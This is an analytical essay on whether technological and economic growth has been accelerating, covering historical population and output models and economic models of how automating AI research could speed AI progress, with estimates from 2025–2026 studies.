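Comparing the brain's efficiency with a chip's requires an estimate of how much the brain computes, and those estimates vary enormously. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each may carry 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered several estimation methods in a 2020 report and favoured roughly that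 range, but he didn't rule out much higher figures, because this count may leave out some brain chemistry that matters.

At 20 watts, the range corresponds to 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. At the low end, a Rubin site is already more efficient than the brain, even with 16-bit numbers. At the high end, the brain is about 360 times as efficient as the site is with 4-bit numbers, and roughly matches the ceiling that Ho and his colleagues estimated. The Landauer limit gives a firmer upper bound of 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second for 20 watts at body temperature.

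Matching the brain's efficiency may not be necessary. A 100-megawatt data center uses as much power as five million brains. Even if its chips needed a thousand times as much energy as the brain for the same thinking, it could do as much thinking as 5,000 people working around the clock.

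## Whether growth as a whole has been accelerating

The accelerando picture is about technological change as a whole, not only computing. Nobody can measure such change directly, so researchers use world population and total economic output as substitutes. For most of history, population depended on how much food people knew how to produce. Growth in both measures sped up over thousands of years, then slowed from about the 1970s.

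### A population curve that went to infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist, and two colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve that fitted them best was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is almost exactly 1, which makes this hyperbolic growth. The formula reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday.

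In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows as numbers rise. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained their curve by suggesting that a larger human population might get better at keeping itself alive, because people can communicate and work together.

Researchers marked the appointed day with a conference in Vienna, as Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports. By then the formula was far from the truth:

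| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% | 0.9% |

Population growth fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was then larger than the formula predicted and took about twenty more years to fall below the prediction. This is why IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the break to around 1993, while others date it to the 1970s.

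### Why more people might mean faster progress

The economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Inventing something costs the same no matter how many people use it, so a larger population can afford more inventions. It also has more potential inventors. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until it uses up the available food.

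Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A × p^α

where α is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is therefore A × p^(α − 1). Whenever it rises above subsistence, the population grows until income is back where it started. In the long run, the population's growth rate is 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology. If α is 2/3, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

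Kremer then assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)] × p²

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate doubles when the population doubles. If the model were exactly right, the last column of the table below, calculated from Kremer's data, would be constant.

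| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year to next estimate | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

From the year 1 to 1980 the population grew 26-fold, while the last column stayed within a factor of about two. The table leaves out several periods of plague and war in which growth stopped or reversed. The model fits much worse before the year 1. The growth rate divided by population was about twenty times higher in 5000 BC, when there were five million people, than in the year 1, when there were 170 million.

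A more general research equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1992, removes some of this mismatch:

dA/dt = g × p × A^φ

Kremer's simple model is the case φ = 1. If φ is smaller, existing technology helps less with the next invention, and a fixed number of inventors produces a falling percentage growth rate. With φ = 0 and α = 2/3, population growth is proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p. The last column would then fall by a factor of about three between 5000 BC and the year 1, still much less than it falls in the data.

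Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other. When the ice melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. His model predicts this order, but five cases are very few, and these places also differed in climate, crops and animals.

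### A few eras instead of one curve

The same history also fits a series of steady growth periods with fast transitions between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years with a few exponentials, each of which eventually outgrew the one before. His simpler version adds the exponentials together. He preferred a version that combines an old economy x with a new economy y as

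(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is ordinary addition. The switch to the new economy is sharper when a is larger and very slow when a is close to 0.

| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version | Became dominant, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | – | – |
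| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The parameter *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. It was only 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

In Hanson's account, growth accelerates only in the transitions between eras. His model therefore combines bursts with long-run acceleration. It also means that people in the middle of an era can't tell from their own growth figures whether a faster era is coming.

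His preferred model had an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola. The comparison is uneven because his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. A better test is whether a model can predict data it wasn't fitted to. Using figures up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

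The preferred version has also matched the data poorly since Hanson published it. In 2020, when the old and new economies were supposed to be the same size, the growth rate should have been halfway between theirs, or about 5.5 percent a year. World output has grown by roughly 3 to 3.5 percent a year since 2000.

Each of Hanson's eras grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. If another transition were similar, output would double every one to two weeks, and he thought this could happen within a century. Hanson (2000), a later version of the paper, says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change. That is about as much as two economic transitions can support. (He counted the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier era, which gives a third.)

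Hanson also recognized the obstacles to faster growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he argued that a technology can make the whole economy grow much faster only if it improves almost everything, because the parts that improve slowest limit the rest. Even if power stations had produced electricity for free, customers would have saved little, because most of their bill paid for delivery.

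### How much the ancient figures can show

Kremer, who studied population, and Hanson, who studied output, used much of the same data, so their findings support each other less than they seem to. Hanson's output series came from the economist Bradford DeLong, who built it on Kremer's population figures (DeLong 1998). DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, so the ancient output figures add almost no information to the population figures.

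Kremer took most of his early figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison, the best-known historian of world output, used the same atlas for most of his estimates for years before 1500.

Estimates of early population are uncertain enough to change the shape of the growth curve. Published estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million for the year 1, and from about 250 million to 345 million for the year 1000. The population could therefore have grown by as much as 0.07 percent a year in the first millennium or shrunk by as much as 0.05 percent. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". David Roodman, who built a more elaborate model of this history, wrote in a comment on *Does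 economic history point toward a singularity* that the data were so bad that it wasn't obvious that mathematics gave more insight than an informal debate.

Growth did speed up enormously. No plausible correction to the figures would give a farming village of 5000 BC a modern growth rate. We can't be sure from the figures whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps, but Yakovenko's recent fit supports at least one step. He found that population followed one curve until about 1700, then switched to a hyperbola on which it grew four times as fast, and he attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. If the earlier curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

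### The slowdown since the 1970s

The record of output since 1800 is much better, and it shows the same turn as the record of population. *Hyperbolic growth*, an online essay, lists how long each doubling of world output took, using DeLong's estimates:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
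| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling took more than twenty years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

Roodman noted in a 2020 article for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation. The philosopher Magnus Vinding was unconvinced. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he points out that nearly all growth rates from 1600 to 1970 were higher than Roodman's model predicts, while all those from 1980 to 2019 were lower, by a widening margin. The recent slowdown is also harder to dismiss than a slow century in antiquity, because a hyperbola has most of its growth in its last few decades, which is when growth slowed.

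Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, thinks the slowdown is permanent. He told the school's magazine, IQ.HSE, that a singularity in the historical data marks the date when acceleration turns into deceleration. He estimates that the world passed one such point in 2018. He expects a weaker wave of acceleration from about 2030, with a turning point in 2106, give or take twenty or thirty years.

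The 2018 date roughly matches the record, since growth had already begun to slow. There is much less evidence for the 2106 date. Korotayev divides history into four ages, which last 30,000 years, 9,400 years, 525 years and, for the present one, 135 to 160 years. The ages do not shorten by a constant factor. The second is about a third as long as the first, the third is an eighteenth as long as the second, and the fourth is between a quarter and a third as long as the third. He relies instead on the proportions of the phases within each age, but those depend on where a historian places the boundaries between phases.

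Modis, who argues that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger one, puts the peak earlier. Culpepper (2015) recounts in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* that in 2002 Modis merged milestones from thirteen lists, one of them his own, and fitted a logistic curve with its midpoint around 1990. Only data from the twelve years after 1990 could clearly distinguish this curve from an exponential, and in 2002 nobody yet knew which events of those years would matter. Culpepper objects that K, the curve's upper limit, applies to things made of matter but not to ideas. This may be true, but ideas can get harder to find even if there are infinitely many of them.

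In the latest forecast of this kind, Yakovenko expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. United Nations figures put it already above that peak, at about 8.3 billion, and the UN expects growth to continue until the 2080s. Knowing that hyperbolic growth has to end is not enough to predict what will follow it.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The American economist Robert Gordon attributes the slowdown to the nature of the inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed almost every part of life between 1870 and 1970, and that most of those changes, such as replacing wells with taps, can happen only once.

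His main evidence is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the effects of more work, more education and more capital. In the United States it grew at these rates:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Growth rose after 1994 with the computer boom, but only for a decade, and it reached little more than half the earlier rate. Growth in output per hour, a simpler measure, has picked up since Gordon wrote, from about 1.5 percent a year in 2005–2019 to around 2 percent in 2019–2025. That is still below the roughly 3 percent of 1995–2004 and the 2.8 percent of the first decades after the Second World War.

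Growth slowed even though research expanded. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Moore's law is their clearest case. Transistor density kept growing by about 35 percent a year, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by nearly 7 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen, so research productivity is down by a factor of 41. The four economists found that research productivity declined similarly for crop yields and new drugs. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

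These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. A 35 percent improvement to a chip in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so each researcher was adding far more transistors than before. Thomas Philippon, another economist, argued in 2022 that productivity in general grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, researchers may not be doing worse. But when growth comes in constant amounts, the percentage growth rate falls, and the accelerando picture requires that rate to rise or at least hold steady.

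The AI researcher François Chollet had proposed much the same thing about science. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Suppose each discovery takes m times as much effort as the one before. Then n discoveries take a total effort roughly proportional to mⁿ. If total effort grows as e^(rt), the number of discoveries after t years is about

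n = rt / ln m

which is a straight line. If effort stops growing, discoveries keep coming but ever more slowly.

By Chollet's figures, the number of scientists doubled every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and grew tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. With m = 2, his argument implies a discovery every 50 years in the earlier period and every 15 years in the later one. Progress would have been linear within each period but more than three times as fast in the second, so his argument is consistent with some acceleration.

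To support the idea that discoveries get exponentially harder, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random difficulty and importance. Each researcher in turn picked the best ones within their capacity. The first made discoveries worth 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. This decline was slower than exponential, which would have left the third with 120. A more basic problem is that the field contains a fixed number of discoveries, so they are bound to run out. Chollet made a similar assumption when he concluded that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless it received exponentially growing computing power. He recognised that new fields open up, but assumed that they too would get exponentially harder to find.

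Chollet later cited a 2018 survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as support. They asked scientists at leading universities which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field mattered more, repeating the question for many pairs. Physicists rated the 1910s to 1930s highest. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries since the war came out only slightly ahead, despite a huge increase in the number of scientists and their funding. This fits linear progress fairly well. But the Nobel committees award about the same number of prizes every decade, so the survey could detect an increase in how great the discoveries were, but hardly an increase in how many great discoveries there were.

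### What output figures miss

Economic statistics may understate recent progress. Statisticians track inflation by comparing the price of the same product over time, which they can't do for a new product. A free search engine adds little to GDP beyond the advertising it sells.

The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that American output would have been at least $3 trillion higher in 2015 without the slowdown since 2004. That was far more than the estimates he could find of digital value missing from the output statistics. A later survey led by Erik Brynjolfsson found a much higher value, with the median respondent wanting about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Multiplied by the number of American adults, that would be more than $3 trillion.

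But people would presumably demand even more to live without running water or antibiotics, and GDP missed most of their value too. Undercounting can explain the slowdown only if the uncounted share of progress has grown since about 1970, and nobody has shown that it has. Gordon thinks GDP undercounted the earlier inventions more.

### Whether slower population growth is the cause

Kremer's theory can account for part of the slowdown. In his more general model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise for a while. Once people are rich enough, further increases in income lead them to have fewer children instead of more. Technology then raises living standards without adding inventors, so the feedback between population and technology weakens.

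Jones's equation shows what this does to progress. If φ is less than 1 and the number of inventors grows at a steady rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of

n / (1 − φ)

World population growth has fallen from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to less than 1 percent. If inventors remained a fixed share of the population, the long-run growth rate of technology would also fall by more than half, even if no technology reached a ceiling.

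Slower population growth doesn't fit the timing of the American slowdown, however. Productivity growth dropped around 1970, when the babies of the postwar boom were reaching working age and the number of researchers was still rising fast. Since then countries have kept adding researchers by educating more people and employing a larger share of them in research. Bloom and his colleagues found that those extra researchers achieved little extra growth, which slower population growth can't explain. Population growth matters more for the coming decades, because the share of people who do research can't rise forever. Once it stops rising, research can keep expanding only if something other than births supplies the researchers, and AI is the obvious candidate.

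## What changes when machines do the research

Machine intelligence may be an exception to the slowdown in research, because it is a product of research that can also do research. A new drug rarely helps anyone discover the next one, but a better AI system may help design its successor. A company can also run as many copies of the system as its chips allow, whereas a human researcher takes decades to raise and train.

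In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

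The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because they leave open how much better each machine is than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, and each later improvement is half the previous one. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap by proposing that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence he compared Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in design ability, he argued, led to the computer in one case and to nothing important in the other. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still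 available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad is right that one example can't establish a rule about every later generation of machines.

### The research-feedback model

Economists have turned Good's question into one about two numbers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be research effort. Apart from a constant,

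growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower than 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, quadrupling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The equation is Jones's, with φ = 1 − β and an exponent added to the number of researchers.

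With human researchers, A can grow steadily only if their number keeps growing. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ − β = 0.2, that is 13 percent less time, and with λ − β = −0.2 it is 15 percent more. If the first doubling takes 12 months, A reaches these levels after:

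| Improvement in A | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million-fold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 billion-fold | 7.6 years | 30 years | 424 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months, at which point the formula reaches infinity. A small difference between λ and β therefore determines whether growth explodes within eight years or takes centuries to go as far. It has much less effect on the first few doublings, which are all that anyone could observe in advance.

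The loop resembles the one in Kremer's theory of population, but AI researchers would need only chips and electricity.

Ord points out that the model describes a growing quantity of AI labour rather than growing intelligence. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI cleverer. It also assumes that AI can do every part of the research.

### Estimates of the feedback

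Economists often combine the two exponents into the ratio r = λ/β, so growth accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r at about 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. If λ = 1, those values mean:

| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 times as long |
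| 1.2 | 0.83 | 11% shorter |
| 3.6 | 0.28 | 39% shorter |

The range includes both a rapid slowdown and a rapid explosion, so the central estimate is only weak evidence for acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden's model has two other main parameters. They expected software progress to become about 8 times as fast when AI first replaced human researchers, with a range of 2 to 32. They also estimated that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching its limits. After running the model many times with different values, they estimated about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten years' progress in that time.

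The estimate of the limits came largely from asking people to guess how far efficiency could rise above the brain's. A coauthor agreed in a comment on the study that the estimate was especially speculative and should have had a much wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

Even if r is below 1, and feedback is therefore too weak to sustain an explosion, the initial speed-up could still produce a very large burst of progress. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every 12 months, and automation suddenly cuts this to 1.5 months. If λ − β = −0.2, each doubling then takes 15 percent longer than the last, and progress returns to its old pace after 15 doublings. Those doublings improve A about 33,000-fold in just under six years, compared with fifteen years at the old pace.

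### Generation times and ceilings

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately did slightly better research. In practice someone has to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that it determines whether growth can approach infinity.

The hyperbolic equation dA/dt = 0.1A², starting from A = 1, reaches infinity at year 10. If improvements instead take effect only once a year, each year's A equals the previous year's A plus 0.1 times its square. A is then only 6.1 in year 10, about 400 in year 14, and 26 million in year 16. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many steps come before it.

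To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop would have to run infinitely many times, with generation times shrinking towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Ord considers this very unlikely. If a generation can't take less than three months and each one doubles A, growth settles at a factor of 16 a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. Their generation times differ greatly. In Ord's examples, an AI might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, while a better method for the main stage of training takes months. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research,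 so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones advance too.

A ceiling changes the shape of the curve as well. Ord models one by subtracting a term that is negligible at first and eventually cancels all growth. A simple way to do this is to multiply growth by (1 − A/K), as in the logistic equation:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β) × (1 − A/K)

The result is an S-curve with an explosive start. With λ − β = 0.2 and a first doubling of about 12 months, A gets halfway to a ceiling of 1,000 times its starting level after about 70 months. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher, A gets halfway after about 87 months, so the plateau comes less than a year and a half later.

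So the fact that the curve must flatten is little help in predicting how much will change first. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and some predictions would remain intractable. Silicon chips and neural networks may level off well below what other designs could achieve, and training data may lack information that some skills require. Growth might also stall much earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

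Ord thinks the most plausible path starts at the human pace of progress, with a constant doubling time. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall and growth speeds up. Once generation times reach a minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it then flattens as A approaches its ceiling. This path is an accelerando for a while but a single burst overall, so it does not clearly support either picture. Even without lasting acceleration, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

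### Whether the growth could last

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He doubts it partly because ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and points out that an AI would have to fish in the same depleted pond. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large after many rounds of self-improvement.

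But falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out acceleration, because research effort also compounds if AI supplies it. For example, under Moore's law, transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7 percent. If the model fits these steady rates, each doubling of research effort produced between four and five doublings of density (r was between 4 and 5). In that case, progress would have accelerated if each doubling of density had also doubled research effort.

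Thorstad uses the same history more successfully against Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined AI capability doubling every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, which he thought was broadly in line with Moore's law and past software advances. On that assumption, progress gets easier as AI improves, and adding AI researchers makes growth hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that research effort on chips rose 18-fold, and that faster hardware isn't the same as greater intelligence.

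He also relies on that distinction when he claims that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. He notes that computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972 if their intelligence had grown in proportion to their transistors.

Ord doesn't mention Thorstad, but he explains why the chess result depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A player rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating them, and a player 800 points above has hundred-to-one odds. An AI that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially on the more basic measure. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't provide evidence for an explosion, which depends on how much each improvement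 helps with AI research. Chess ratings don't measure that.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay first posted on Stross's blog, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one about 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be about 19 percent, and together all the improvements after the first AI would amount to one further doubling.

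In this calculation, every AI has the same amount of time and starts from nothing. If each one could add its work to its predecessors' work, intelligence would keep rising without limit under the same square rule, but by a roughly constant amount per generation, which is slower than exponential growth. Naam's example therefore supports his doubts about a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't show that improvement would stop.

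Naam also points out that this kind of feedback loop already exists. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and many processors to design better processors, and the doubling time stayed roughly constant. He adds that the first AI smarter than a person won't be smarter than the tens of thousands of people whose work made it possible. Intel's example shows that partial feedback can continue for decades without an explosion. The example is weaker evidence about full automation, because faster chips didn't give Intel more engineers, whereas more efficient AI software would give a company more AI researchers.

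Thorstad accepts that research may improve AI a little beyond its present level before falling productivity becomes a severe problem. He makes a reasonable case against assuming that growth will last through many orders of magnitude, but most of his case is compatible with a shorter burst.

### Bottlenecks

Even very capable AI systems doing research may be held up by bottlenecks they can't speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds such bottlenecks to the basic model. The most immediate is computing power for experiments. The paper cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

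How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Let L be AI labour and E the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If research effort is √(L × E), increasing L a thousandfold while E stays fixed raises it 32-fold. If research effort is 2/(1/L + 1/E), the same increase doesn't quite double it. In a 2025 study, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

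Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about overcoming such limits. They argue from past software progress that if AI automates research, feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of that research. They recognize that training a new system takes months and that many experiments need a lot of computing power, but they find possible workarounds for both. For example, an AI could make training more efficient, so that the next generation takes less time to train. Ord agrees that this would speed up progress, but expects training times to reach a minimum.

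Running smaller experiments would also save computing power, but some improvements work well only in large systems. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. Researchers may have found such improvements because they expected computing power to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might find others that suit smaller systems.

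AI may also be good at improving only some parts of its own design. Suppose a system needs two processes, and its total compute is the sum of what each one uses. Then 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is the system's overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If A₁ and A₂ start out equal and AI can improve only A₂, overall efficiency can never more than double, however much AI improves A₂. Progress then stalls until AI can also improve A₁. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are very likely, which would give AI research its own bursts and plateaus.

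Physical trials take longer than experiments on a computer. A drug has to be tested on patients, and a new chip design needs a factory that can make it. Better planning can reduce the number of trials but can't shorten the time a patient takes to recover. AI research has an unusual advantage because most of its experiments run on chips that companies already own. Software could therefore speed up well before medicine or manufacturing does.

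An AI can test whether a program runs faster and learn from the result, but a business plan or a line of research that may take years to produce results is much harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that acceleration is more likely in the near term in "narrow" abilities where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, than in the broad abilities that matter for the whole economy. Narrow progress may spread, for example if it leads to systems that learn new skills from very little data.

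Some tasks may also stay with people because AI does them badly or because nobody trusts it with them. By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In one of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another found weaknesses in both AI's research taste and its ability to carry out a project. In the AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

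### The evidence in 2026

Most evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies that build it. In a survey for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, its AI model from April 2026, the company's staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the 2025 models.

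None of these figures measures the speed of research directly. People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers more widely in 2026 and got estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. In its 2025 experiment, AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, but it has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Claude could lead much of the research without doubling its speed, because the tasks that remain with people can still limit the overall pace.

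Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, used such figures to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more human researchers or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their model, acceleration requires

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

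The return to research, r in the earlier model, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so r equals 1. A unit of software progress is a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, which adds about 6.5 points to the index. The remaining factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least about 15 percent.

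Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineers were still unclear. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, scored 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 percent per point. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points, which at that rate would raise research effort by a factor of 1.9, but research effort would need to triple for acceleration to sustain itself. The economists conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be strengthening.

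The result is sensitive to the inputs, and the errors don't all point the same way:

| Change to the calculation | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| Productivity only doubled | 4% | 15% |
| Productivity rose fourfold, but labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and labour is only part of research. An earlier estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. The fourfold gain would be enough if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is rising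 faster for the same progress, the return to research is lower and acceleration is harder to sustain.

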